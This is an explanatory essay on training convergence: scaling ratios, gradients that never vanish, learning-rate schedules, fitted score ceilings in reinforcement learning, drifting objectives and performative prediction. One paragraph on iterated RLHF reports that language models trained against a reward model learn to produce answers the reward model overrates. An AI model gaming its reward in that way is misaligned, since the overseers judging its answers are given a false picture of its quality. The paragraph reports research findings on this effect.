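According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training tokens to active parameters has grown by a factor of 3.1 per year since 2022 among models with published weights. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for any given token. The distinction matters for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of the network at a time. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Twenty tokens per parameter would be 32 trillion tokens counting all its parameters and about 1 trillion counting only the active ones.

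*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the high ratios to the compute needed to run a model after training. The rule of 20 leaves this out because it minimises loss for a given training budget. Under the refitted formula, a model with 35 billion parameters matches Chinchilla's loss if it trains on about 3.6 trillion tokens. This takes 30% more training compute than Chinchilla, but running the model then takes half as much compute per token. The savings offset the extra training compute once users have run about 2.5 trillion tokens through the model.

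The loss can still be falling when the ratio is high. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) tracked the loss of OLMo 2 7B on 10,000 passages of web text and found that it dropped steeply at first, then levelled off slowly. The paper contrasts this with small image classifiers, which see the same pictures many times and can stop improving on them.

*ZGCM-1* (2026) evaluates 54 saved versions of a model over 4.19 trillion tokens of general pre-training. By 2.5 trillion tokens, the model had made 92% of its total gain on MMLU, a set of exam questions. The last 1.7 trillion tokens, two fifths of the run, still added 2.6 points on MMLU, 2.0 on school mathematics problems and 2.8 on a test of common sense. The developers then switched to a different mix of data because the returns had become small and uneven. Test scores are only indirect evidence about the loss, but these suggest that the model was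 still improving when general pre-training ended.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the refitted formula gives a data term of 0.032 and predicts that the last tenth of the run, 1.5 trillion tokens, lowers the loss by about 0.001. Kaplan and colleagues found differences of about 0.05 between runs that differed only in their random seed, so comparing single runs would not reveal a change of 0.001. The estimate is rough because the formula's constants come from other models trained on other text, in runs of at most 500 billion tokens. Whatever the constants, a power law never becomes flat, so "the loss has stopped falling" can only mean that it is falling too slowly to detect or to justify the expense of more training.

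*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* measured how much four of these models gained from further training on newer text. On test items from after the models' original cutoff dates, OLMo 2 7B gained 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, Gemma 3 1B gained 0.07 and OLMo 2 1B gained 0.05. Gains shrank as the ratio of tokens to parameters rose, except for Llama 3.1 8B, which gained only 0.02. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and the smaller models also tend to have the higher ratios.

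### A steady loss and a gradient that does not vanish

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, trained ResNet-101, a large image classifier, on ImageNet for 90 epochs and cut the step size tenfold every 30 epochs. The loss levelled off in each stage, but the gradient stayed roughly the same size throughout.

To check whether the gradient had failed to shrink because training was too short or its steps too large, Zhang and co-authors ran the classifier for 300 epochs with a constant step size of 0.01. The classifier made no clear progress after about epoch 50, and the gradient still did not shrink. Smaller steps led to larger gradients.

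A small sample of images exaggerates the size of the gradient, so measurement error could also have produced the nonzero estimate. The estimate was 2.68 with a few hundred images, but with more than 100,000 it settled near 0.7, well above zero.

ResNet-101's activation functions also have kinks, points where the slope jumps, and a training run can bounce back and forth across them. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues trained Transformer-XL, a language model without kinks, on WikiText-103, a dataset of Wikipedia articles. Its gradient did not vanish either, whether the step size decayed or stayed at one of three constant values. This agrees with the 2024 measurements on GPT-2 described earlier.

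The gradient did go to zero for a network trained on CIFAR-10, the smaller image set. This is expected because the network fitted its training data almost perfectly and its loss was close to the minimum. Zhang and colleagues conclude that theorems about stationary points may still describe networks that fit all their data, but not larger tasks where the loss stays well above zero. Pre-training on text is such a task, because even a perfect predictor has a loss of $E$.

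They explain the steady loss by the distribution of the weights, which can settle while the weights keep moving, as in the shop's system with a constant step size. A simple case without noise is the loss $w^2$ with a step size of 1. The slope is $2w$, so each step takes $w$ to $-w$. A run that starts at 1 jumps between 1 and −1 forever, and at both points the loss is 1 and the slope has size 2. If we pick one of the two points with equal probability and take a step, we are still equally likely to be at either point. A distribution that a training step leaves unchanged is called an invariant measure. The average loss under an invariant measure stays constant even while the weights move.

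Zhang and colleagues prove a weaker result for real networks. With weight decay, a small enough step size and starting weights within a certain bound, the average change in the training loss per step goes to zero at a rate of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ over $n$ steps. The proof does not need the smoothness assumption that earlier theorems rely on. But apart from noise, the average change per step is the total change divided by $n$, which must go to zero for any loss that stays within fixed bounds, so the theorem does not show how low the loss gets. The average loss may not even approach a limit. Zhang and colleagues cite a continuous update rule under which such averages fluctuate forever.

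They also prove that once the distribution has settled away from stationary points, one step with a sufficiently smaller step size lowers the average loss. In the example with $w^2$, a step of size 0.1 from either point cuts the loss from 1 to 0.64. In the ResNet-101 run, the loss also dropped each time the step size did.

### Schedules that decay to a planned end

Developers use this effect by shrinking the step size towards the end of a run. A common choice is a cosine schedule, in which the step size follows half a cosine wave from a peak down to a low value at the last planned step. This curve depends on the planned length of the run, so the budget affects the size of every step, including the early ones.

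The shop's system shows how much a planned end can matter. In the version that stores its estimate directly as a weight $w$, a constant step size of 0.05 leaves $w$ moving around 12, and its loss exceeds the minimum by $(w-12)^2$. The table gives the expected excess after 1,000 steps when the step size starts at 0.05:

| Schedule | Expected excess loss |
|---|---|
| Constant | 0.32 |
| Steady decay to zero over 2,000 steps, stopped halfway | 0.16 |
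| Constant for 800 steps, then decay to zero over 200 | 0.06 |
| Steady decay to zero over 1,000 steps | 0.03 |

All four runs use the same number of examples. The run that stops halfway through a longer plan has nearly six times the excess of the run that was planned to end there.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained language models with cosine learning-rate schedules between 1 and 5 times as long as the actual run, and found that performance was clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25% too long. Across their training curves, the lowest loss at each level of compute always occurred in the last 15% of a run.

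This helps explain why Kaplan and colleagues recommended such large models. They used one learning-rate schedule length for all their runs and measured the loss at intermediate points, where it was higher than shorter runs with matching schedules would have reached. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that this distorted the estimated value of data and contributed to the advice to spend extra compute mainly on model size.

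Planned schedules also make asymptotic guarantees harder to apply. Robbins and Monro's theorem describes one endless sequence of steps, and a finite run is the beginning of that sequence. With a planned end, the first half of a 2-trillion-token run is not the same as a 1-trillion-token run, because the step sizes differ from early on. As $D$ grows without bound, the scaling formula therefore describes a series of separate runs, each with a longer plan than the last, rather than a single run that continues.

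A developer can leave the length of a run open by holding the step size constant and starting a short decay when the budget is about to run out. The first 800 steps in the third row of the table don't depend on when the run will end, so the shop could continue from the same saved weight if it found more money. The short decay removes about four fifths of the excess that a constant step size leaves, although a decay planned from the start removes more. Kaplan and colleagues tried many schedules on a model with 3 million parameters and found that the schedule's shape hardly mattered, as long as the step sizes had a large enough total and shrank almost to zero at the end. This result supports a late decay, but the model was more than 20,000 times smaller than Chinchilla.

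Runs can also end for reasons unrelated to the loss, such as when the hardware is needed elsewhere. A run that ends before its learning rate decays keeps the error that the decay would have removed.

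## Whether a performance ceiling can be read from a finite run

A developer who has to stop a run may still want to know how good the model would have become with unlimited compute. The usual method is to choose a formula relating score to compute, fit its constants to the scores measured so far, and calculate the value it approaches as compute grows without bound. That value is the fitted ceiling, or a floor if the objective is a loss. The measurements constrain the curve only over the range of compute that the run covered, so the fitted ceiling depends heavily on the choice of formula.

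### The sigmoid law

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used this method on language models trained with rewards for solving mathematics problems. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, where a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one chip. Every 100 training steps they measured the pass rate, the share of correct answers, on 1,000 problems kept out of training. They then fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the pass rate $R$ after compute $C$:

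$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which half of the total gain has been made, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. If $B = 1$, the share of the gain made by compute $C$ is $C/(C + C_{\text{mid}})$, so reaching 90% of the gain takes 9 times the midpoint compute and reaching 99% takes 99 times. If $B = 1.7$, they take about 3.6 and 15 times the midpoint compute.

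The longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and co-authors fitted the curve to the scores between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, and the later scores followed the prediction closely. The fit gave a ceiling of 0.645, a midpoint of about 10,900 GPU-hours and a $B$ of 1.70.

This test was easier than the doubling of compute suggests. With those constants, the run had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000, so the pass rate could rise by at most about 0.03 in the second half. A prediction of no change would also have been nearly right. The fitted ceilings of three repeated runs with a smaller batch varied by up to 0.015 in either direction.

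The same run also shows how much the formula matters. A power law fitted to the same points gives a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually answer every problem correctly. If the fit leaves out the points before 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's ceiling drops to 0.74, while the sigmoid's stays at 0.645. Khatri and colleagues reject the value of 1.0 because the measured curve levels off near 0.65, but they know this only because they kept the run going. (Their search for the best sigmoid considered only ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80, so it could not have returned 1.0.)

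At high compute the sigmoid and the power law are almost the same, since the sigmoid approaches $A - D/C^B$ for a constant $D$. Khatri and colleagues report that a power law fitted only to late points, such as those between 30,000 and 60,000 GPU-hours, gives the right ceiling. By then the run has made most of its gain, so there is little left to predict.

### A different ceiling for each recipe

Khatri and colleagues' preferred combination of settings, which they call ScaleRL, has different ceilings when they change one part of the set-up:

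| Set-up | Fitted ceiling | Midpoint in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, batch of 768 | 0.610 | 2,500 |
| Same model, batch of 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,900 |
| Same model, batch of 768, longer answers allowed | 0.645 | 11,300 |
| Larger mixture-of-experts model, Llama-4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,200 |

One large shift in the fitted ceiling came from a change in numerical precision. In these runs, one program generates the answers and another updates the weights, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio of these probabilities, so small mismatches distort it. When Khatri and co-authors computed the model's last layer in 32-bit arithmetic in both programs, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. The reward, the model and the problems did not change, so 0.52 was not the best value the objective could take.

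The fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in tests with the full ScaleRL recipe, which uses a different loss function. The effect of a change on the ceiling therefore depends on the other settings. A fitted ceiling applies to one recipe, starting model and dataset, so a developer can't use it to predict what a better recipe would achieve.

Early scores can also rank two recipes in the wrong order. According to the fitted curves, the small-batch run has made 90% of its gain by 8,000 GPU-hours, and the large-batch run 37%. A developer who stopped both runs at that point would choose the small batch, even though it has the lower ceiling.

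The formula also assumes that the run stays stable, because the fitted curve can only rise. One older recipe, based on the training of DeepSeek's R1 model, became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. A growing share of answers ran over the length limit, and performance fell.

### Curves that agree and then part

If a run stops early, it may be impossible to tell a low ceiling from a high one, even if the sigmoid is the right formula. For example, one sigmoid that starts at zero could have a ceiling of 0.6, a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours and $B = 1$, while another that starts at zero could have a ceiling of 0.9, a midpoint of 2,100 GPU-hours and $B = 0.9$.

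| GPU-hours | Ceiling 0.6 | Ceiling 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| 300 | 0.138 | 0.133 |
| 1,000 | 0.300 | 0.305 |
| 10,000 | 0.545 | 0.723 |
| 100,000 | 0.594 | 0.873 |

Between 100 and 1,000 GPU-hours, the curves differ by at most 0.007, a gap that evaluation noise could easily hide. At 10,000 GPU-hours, they differ by 0.18.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics and programming. They fitted the scores up to step 200 with the sigmoid and with a log-linear law, in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score. Both fitted well, explaining between 84% and 99% of the variation on each of five benchmarks.

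They then continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The run on mathematics alone followed the log-linear law more closely. The run on mathematics and programming levelled off, so the sigmoid predicted it better and the log-linear law increasingly overestimated its scores. Predictions were more reliable for mathematics than for programming and planning. Cheng and colleagues base these judgements on plots and do not report the size of the errors.

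The log-linear law cannot hold forever, because scores cannot exceed 100%. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the line fitted to the second run would pass 100% after about 1.3 million GPU-hours.

The sigmoid avoids this, but the ceilings it gives can be almost arbitrary. The next table compares the scores at step 200 with the ceilings Cheng and colleagues obtained when they measured compute in GPU-hours and in training steps. AIME 2025 is another set of 30 competition problems, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

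| Training data and benchmark | Score at step 200 | Ceiling from GPU-hours | Ceiling from steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, AIME 2025 | 25.2% | 26.2% | 25.9% |
| Mathematics, LiveCodeBench | 35.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Both, AIME 2025 | 31.4% | 35.8% | 36.2% |
| Both, LiveCodeBench | 36.7% | 48.5% | 38.0% |

The 100% in the second row is the largest value the fit allowed. In the last row, changing the unit of compute moves the fitted ceiling by more than ten percentage points, although the scores are the same. Cheng and colleagues say that such fitted values do not establish long-run ceilings.

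Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, decided not to estimate ceilings for most of their runs. They pre-trained small language models on human chess games, then trained them with rewards on chess puzzles. Most of the 36 reward-training runs ended while performance was still rising, so the team fitted the log-linear law and described it as a local approximation.

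To test the law, they left out one run at a time and predicted its scores from the model's size and the amount of pre-training data. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they left out every run of their largest model, it was 0.048. These errors are small partly because many of the curves are nearly flat. For most runs, the prediction was worse than a horizontal line at the run's own average. The test also measures how well the law predicts other models' scores at amounts of compute already in the data, so it gives little evidence about what longer training would do.

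Only the smallest of the four model sizes, with 20 million parameters, trained long enough to level off. Its ten runs had fitted ceilings between 0.12 and 0.47, and the ceilings were higher for runs that started from better pre-trained models. Shen and colleagues estimate that finding the ceilings of the larger models would take roughly ten times as much compute per run.

### Unlimited compute on limited text

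The lowest achievable loss in pre-training is also hard to estimate from finite runs. When Besiroglu and colleagues refit the scaling formula, the estimated loss of a perfect predictor rose from 1.69 to about 1.82. This change was more than three times as large as the change in the estimate of Chinchilla's loss.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss could go with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens and let the models read them many times. With ordinary settings, the loss on new text eventually rose if they added more passes or more parameters, because the models overfitted their training data. Much stronger weight decay, up to about 30 times the usual amount, prevented this. The loss then fell steadily over four model sizes between 150 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and they fitted it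 with

$$L = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. The floor of 3.43 is their estimate for an infinitely large model. The formula gives about 3.47 for the largest model they trained, so the extrapolation is short, and repeating the experiment with different random seeds changed the floor by at most 0.02.

"Unlimited compute" here means ever larger models, not ever longer training. The best settings used only 8 or 16 passes through the text, and training longer made the models worse on new text. The limit that matters to the developer is therefore not the one in a convergence theorem, where training on the same data never ends.

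The figure of 3.43 is also not the lowest loss that those tokens allow. Kim and colleagues trained several models separately and combined their predictions, which is called an ensemble. They estimated the floor for an ensemble of infinitely many 300-million-parameter models:

| Recipe for 200 million tokens | Estimated floor |
|---|---|
| One ever larger model | 3.43 |
| Ever more 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 |
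| The same, with settings tuned for large ensembles | 3.27 |

Increasing both the number of models in the ensemble and their size lowers the floor further. An ensemble of only three models has a lower loss than 3.43, the estimate for an infinitely large model under another training recipe. So does a single 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight.

Xu and colleagues lowered the loss in a different way, by training their models to predict each next token both from the original text and from a copy with some tokens hidden at random. With 1.4 billion parameters and 100 million tokens of text, this reduced the loss to 3.317, from 3.347 for a model that already used strong weight decay.

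Their results also explain why Hoffmann and co-authors' formula fits such runs badly. The formula adds separate terms for model size and data, so it predicts that less text raises the loss equally at every model size. Xu and colleagues found that the increase grows with model size. They proposed a formula in which size and data interact, and it predicted held-out runs better. It also fitted Kim and colleagues' runs better than the older formulas did.

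### Solutions that the base model rarely samples

One possible reason for a ceiling below 1 in reward training is that the model almost never answers some problems correctly. In Khatri and colleagues' runs, a problem contributes nothing to an update if all 16 sampled answers receive the same reward. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, at least one of the 16 answers is correct only 1.6% of the time. Researchers disagree about whether training overcomes this. Yue and co-authors (2025), whom Cheng and colleagues cite, found that models trained with rewards solved more problems than their base models when both had a few attempts at each problem, but fewer when both had many. Other researchers have reported that long training increases the number of problems a model can solve.

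Cheng and colleagues tested this by sampling 1,024 answers to each question before and after reward training. The table gives results for their Qwen model. BoxNet is a puzzle about moving boxes to targets, and CodeContests is a set of programming problems.

| Test and training data | Correct at one attempt | Solved within 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 16% → 33% | 90% → 83% |
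| AIME 2025, mathematics | 12% → 24% | 77% → 83% |
| BoxNet, mathematics | 4% → 10% | 34% → 51% |
| CodeContests, both | 20% → 32% | 63% → 60% |

The AIME figures depend on very few answers. The fall on AIME 2024 comes from two questions, one of which the base model had answered correctly three times and the other once. The rise on AIME 2025 comes from two other questions, one of which the trained model solved only once. Neither change is statistically significant. Luck also matters, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct answer to a given question 64% of the time.

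Some individual questions give much stronger evidence. A Gemma model never solved one BoxNet puzzle in 1,024 attempts before training, but solved it 749 times afterwards. No successes in 1,024 attempts suggests a success rate below about 0.3%, so training raised it at least 250-fold. The Qwen model trained on mathematics and programming went from 0 to 74 correct answers on a problem about switching on lamps. Reward training can therefore make a very rare solution common. It can also nearly eliminate correct answers that the model used to give often. On a problem that requires adding up differences between many numbers, the same Qwen model fell from 375 correct answers to none because all its programs had become too slow.

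Cheng and colleagues also used a language model to sort 16 answers per question from each model by solution method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that did not appear among the base model's 16 answers to that question. This is weak evidence that the methods were new, since a method that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

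Chess allows a more direct check because researchers can estimate the probability a model gives each legal move. Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, reward training mostly reinforced correct moves the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also more often reinforced wrong moves. This helps explain why the larger models got better at solving puzzles in one attempt but hardly improved, or got slightly worse, when given 16 attempts. A move just below the 5% threshold is still fairly easy to find, since 16 samples would include it more than half the time. The result therefore supports a weaker claim than the zero-to-749 case does.

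Sampling a rare solution to each problem cannot explain such gains. Cheng and colleagues' mathematics run used about 48,000 training problems and sampled roughly 34 answers to each over 200 steps. If each answer had a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing the solution, the run would have only about a 3% chance of sampling it for a given problem. The test puzzle with 749 successes was not among the training problems, so the model must have learned something from other problems that helped it solve the puzzle.

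In their simplified model of how this could happen, the policy first picks a strategy from a fixed list and then carries it out. When training changes the odds of a strategy on one problem, it also changes them on similar problems. Suppose training raises a strategy's probability from 1% to 50% on a training problem, which multiplies its odds by 99. On a new problem that the policy represents in the same way, the odds also grow 99-fold, so a strategy with a probability of 0.1% rises to about 9%. This avoids the long wait that occurs when the policy has to learn a rare action separately in each state. If the strategy is wrong for the new problem, the same mechanism makes the policy worse at solving that problem.

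The theory shows that a model can solve more problems within a fixed number of attempts without learning any new strategy. It can't settle whether reward training also creates new strategies, because it assumes that the set of strategies is fixed from the start.

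## Training when the data keeps changing

The guarantees described so far mostly assume that the objective stays the same throughout training. If the data changes, the optimum usually moves, so the weights have no fixed point to converge to. At best, they follow the optimum at a distance that depends on how fast it moves, how noisy the data is, and whether the network can still learn.

### Where the movement comes from

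*Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui, 2021) distinguishes two causes of changing data. The data may change for reasons unrelated to the system, as when the shop hires more staff and the waiting time falls, or it may change in response to what the system does.

In reinforcement learning, the policy's actions determine which situations it meets, so every update changes the training data even if the environment stays the same. In a fixed environment, each policy's expected reward is still fixed, so an optimum exists, but the data may lead training away from it. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports such an effect in language models that learn from their own answers. Training mostly reinforced solutions to problems that the models could already solve, which interfered with their ability to solve others.

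The objective itself changes when developers update the reward. They often score a language model's answers with a reward model, a second network trained to predict human judgements. A language model trained against the reward model for long enough learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates. Developers can then collect new judgements, retrain the reward model and continue training the language model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this process, with a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. The overrating shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and the improvements began to level off after three rounds.

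### A target that drifts steadily

Suppose a single weight $w$ estimates a target that moves by $\delta$ at every step. The system observes the target with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and moves $w$ a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the observation $y$:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(y - w)$$

Each step closes a fraction $\eta$ of the gap between $w$ and the target, and the target's movement then widens the gap by $\delta$. On average, the gap stops changing when these two effects are equal, which leaves a lag of $\delta/\eta$. The noise adds its own error. Each step multiplies the variance of $w$ by $(1-\eta)^2$ and adds $\eta^2\sigma^2$, so the variance settles at $\eta\sigma^2/(2-\eta)$, or about $\eta\sigma^2/2$ for small steps. The mean squared error is therefore about

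$$\frac{\delta^2}{\eta^2} + \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2}$$

Larger steps reduce the lag but increase the noise. Setting the derivative of the mean squared error to zero gives the best step size, $\eta = (4\delta^2/\sigma^2)^{1/3}$. With $\delta = 0.001$ and $\sigma = 1$, this is about 0.016, and the mean squared error is about 0.012.

| Step size | Lag | Error from noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
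| 0.001 | 1 | 0.0005 | 1.0 |
| 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.0025 | 0.043 |
| 0.016 | 0.063 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| $1/t$, after 10,000 steps | 5 | 0.0001 | 25 |

Further training cannot reduce the error below 0.012, but averaging eight observations at each step, with $\eta$ adjusted to match, cuts it to a quarter of that.

The step size $1/t$ in the last row meets Robbins and Monro's conditions, so $w$ converges if the target stays still. With this step size, $w$ is the average of all observations so far. When the target drifts, that average lies near the middle of the target's path, so the lag is about $\delta t/2$ and keeps growing. The average is most accurate after about 126 steps, when its error is also 0.012, and then gets worse. An average of only the latest 126 observations would keep the error at 0.012 indefinitely.

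Cutler and colleagues prove a bound with the same trade-off, up to a constant factor, for systems with many weights. The bound also has a third term, which depends on the distance between the starting weights and the optimum and shrinks exponentially during training. They recommend starting with large steps and reducing them towards the best constant step instead of towards zero. If the drift is slow compared with the noise, this schedule reaches the lowest achievable order of error sooner than using the best constant step from the start. Their proof requires strongly convex losses, so it does not cover neural networks in general.

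### Populations that follow a moving optimum

Biologists have derived the same kind of lag for evolving populations. Suppose the best value of some trait, such as body size, increases by $k$ per generation. In a model by Lynch and Lande, which *Eco‐evolutionary community turnover following environmental change* builds on, the population's average eventually trails the best value by a constant distance:

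$$\text{lag} = \frac{k\,V_S}{V_G}$$

Here $V_G$ is the genetic variance of the trait, and $V_S$ is larger when selection is weaker. The ratio $V_G/V_S$ therefore corresponds to the step size $\eta$. If $V_S$ is 40 times $V_G$ and the optimum moves by 0.05 units per generation, the population trails it by 2 units.

Unlike a training run, which only performs worse when it lags, a population that lags too far dies out. *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* uses a related model with a critical lag, beyond which the population shrinks. *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* reports a median time to extinction of 141 generations under steady directional change. Long survival was common only when the change was slow.

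When several fitness peaks move, a population may not end up following the highest one. In the model of *Adaptive dynamics of diverging fitness optima*, a surviving population with two peaks ends up following the one with the larger value of $a - c^2/4$, where $a$ is the peak's height and $c$ its speed. For example, it follows a peak of height 1.5 that moves at speed 0.5 rather than a peak of height 2 that moves at speed 2, because the values are about 1.44 and 1.

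Run-time theory gives similar limits for the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm. In a dynamic version of OneMax, one random bit of the $n$-bit target string changes with probability $p$ at each step. According to *A Survey on Recent Progress in the Theory of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2020), the expected time to reach the target is polynomial only if $p$ is at most of order $\log n/n$. For 100 bits, ignoring constants, that is one change every 22 steps. Even if the algorithm reaches the target, the target soon moves again. *Populations can be essential in tracking dynamic optima* (2016) describes a problem on which the (1+1) algorithm loses a moving target that a suitably configured population can follow.

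A changing objective can also prevent progress even when the optimum stays fixed. Hasebe, Lengler and Ravi (2026), in *The (1+1)-EA in Dynamic Environments*, give the bits of a string of length $n$ the weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and shuffle the weights at every step. Fitness is the total weight of the 1-bits, so the best string is always all 1s. The algorithm flips each bit with probability $\chi/n$. If $\chi$ is below about 1.59, it finds this string in on the order of $n\log n$ steps. Above that threshold, the expected time is exponential in $n$.

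The threshold comes from mutations that repair one wrong bit and damage several right ones. Each weight exceeds the sum of all smaller ones, so the heaviest flipped bit alone decides whether the algorithm accepts the copy. If a mutation flips $k$ bits and only one of them was wrong, the wrong one is the heaviest with probability $1/k$. Accepting the copy then gains one correct bit and loses $k-1$. Near the optimum, nearly all accepted changes are of this kind, and averaging over $k$ gives an expected gain proportional to

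$$2(1-e^{-\chi}) - \chi$$

This is positive only if $\chi$ is below 1.59. At $\chi = 3$, Hasebe and colleagues prove that the search quickly reaches about 73% correct bits and then needs exponential time to improve further. The algorithm still provably finds the optimum eventually with probability one.

### Regret when the optimum moves

The formulas for lag assume steady drift. When the objective may change in any way, theorists bound the regret, which is the system's total loss minus that of a comparison strategy. In static regret, that strategy keeps the single setting that turns out best over the whole run, while in dynamic regret it uses the optimum at each step.

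An example adapted from *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) shows how much static and dynamic regret can differ. The loss is the squared distance to a target that is 0 for the first half of $T$ steps and 1 for the second half. The best fixed output is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.25 at every step. A system that always outputs 0.5 therefore has no static regret, but its dynamic regret is $T/4$ because the comparison strategy, which moves with the target, has zero loss.

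Besbes and colleagues measure the total movement $V$ by taking the largest change in the loss at any setting from one step to the next and adding these changes up over the run. $V$ thus measures how much the loss function changes, which can differ from how far its optimum moves. For bounded convex losses with noisy gradients, they prove that the lowest dynamic regret any method can guarantee is of order

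$$V^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

Restarting an ordinary gradient method every $B$ steps achieves this rate. Within each block, the method's regret against the best fixed setting is of order $\sqrt{B}$, which adds up to $T/\sqrt{B}$ over the $T/B$ blocks. The best fixed setting in each block falls short of the moving optimum by at most $2BV$ in total. Longer blocks reduce the first term and increase the second. The two balance when $B$ is about $(T/V)^{2/3}$, which gives the bound.

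| $V$ over a million steps | Length of each block | Average regret per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |

These figures ignore constants. In the last row, the method restarts at every step, so it cannot learn from the past. The bound is then of order $T$, which is uninformative because bounded losses already limit every strategy's regret to order $T$. Besbes and colleagues prove that if $V$ grows in proportion to $T$, so does the worst-case regret of any method. If $V$ grows more slowly, the average regret per step can go to zero. *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) achieves a rate of the same form without requiring $V$ in advance, in a setting where the system observes only noisy values of the function.

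Performance can be good even when the bound is empty. A target that drifts back and forth at a constant speed within fixed limits makes $V$ grow in proportion to $T$, but at the speed in the earlier example the average squared error would still be only about 0.012. Longer training would not reduce it further.

### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges higher interest to applicants it considers likely to default. The higher interest makes default more likely, so the prediction changes the outcome. If the bank retrains its model on the new outcomes, its predictions change, and the outcomes change again.

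Retraining may still settle at a performatively stable point, where no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the current model's use produces. Retraining on that data leaves the model unchanged, so a stable point replaces the ordinary optimum as the possible endpoint of training.

Suppose the shop retrains its screen every week on that week's reports, and some customers leave when they see a long waiting time, which shortens the queue. If the average report is 15 minutes minus half the displayed time, a display of 12 minutes leads to 9 the next week, then 10.5, then 9.75, approaching the stable value of 10. If customers react more strongly, so that the average report is 22 minutes minus 1.2 times the displayed time, 10 is still a stable value, but a display of 11 leads to 8.8, then 11.4, then 8.3, and the swings keep growing.

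Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the loss is strongly convex and smooth and the data does not react too strongly to the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states the last condition as $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the data reacts, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards, and $\beta$ is its smoothness constant. For the shop's squared error, $\gamma/\beta$ is 1, so a reaction of 0.5 meets the condition and 1.2 does not.

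A stable point need not be the best one. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data that its own use would produce. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With one choice of constants, predicting heads with probability $0.5 + \theta$ makes the coin land heads with probability $0.7 + 0.2\,\theta$ when a certain sign is present, and tails with the same probability when it is absent:

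| | Predicted chance | Actual chance | Squared-error loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable point, $\theta = 0.25$ | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Performative optimum, $\theta = 0.333$ | 83% | 77% | 0.1833 |

The optimum has a lower loss than the stable point because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin easier to predict. A developer who wants accurate forecasts would still prefer the stable point.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions, stable points and performative optima are close to each other. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which the only stable point has the highest performative loss, and in some of them repeated retraining converges to that point.

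### Agents that never stop learning

In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) call a problem continual if none of its best agents ever stops learning. They treat learning as a search through a chosen set of fixed policies, such as the policies given by all settings of a network's weights. An agent stops learning if, after some possible history, it behaves like one member of that set forever.

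Abel and co-authors compared two versions of Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward of each action. The agent faced ten environments with different best policies and could not see which one was active. The active environment changed with probability 0.001 at each step. Over 250 runs, the version with a constant step size earned more reward on average than the version whose step size shrank to zero.

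The definition depends on the chosen set. If the set also contained policies that use recent rewards to infer which environment is active, one of them might be the best possible agent, and it would never need to change. Similarly, the weight $w$ in the drifting-target example never settles, but the rule "move 1.6% of the way towards each observation" stays the same. Whether this system has converged depends on whether we mean its weight or its rule.

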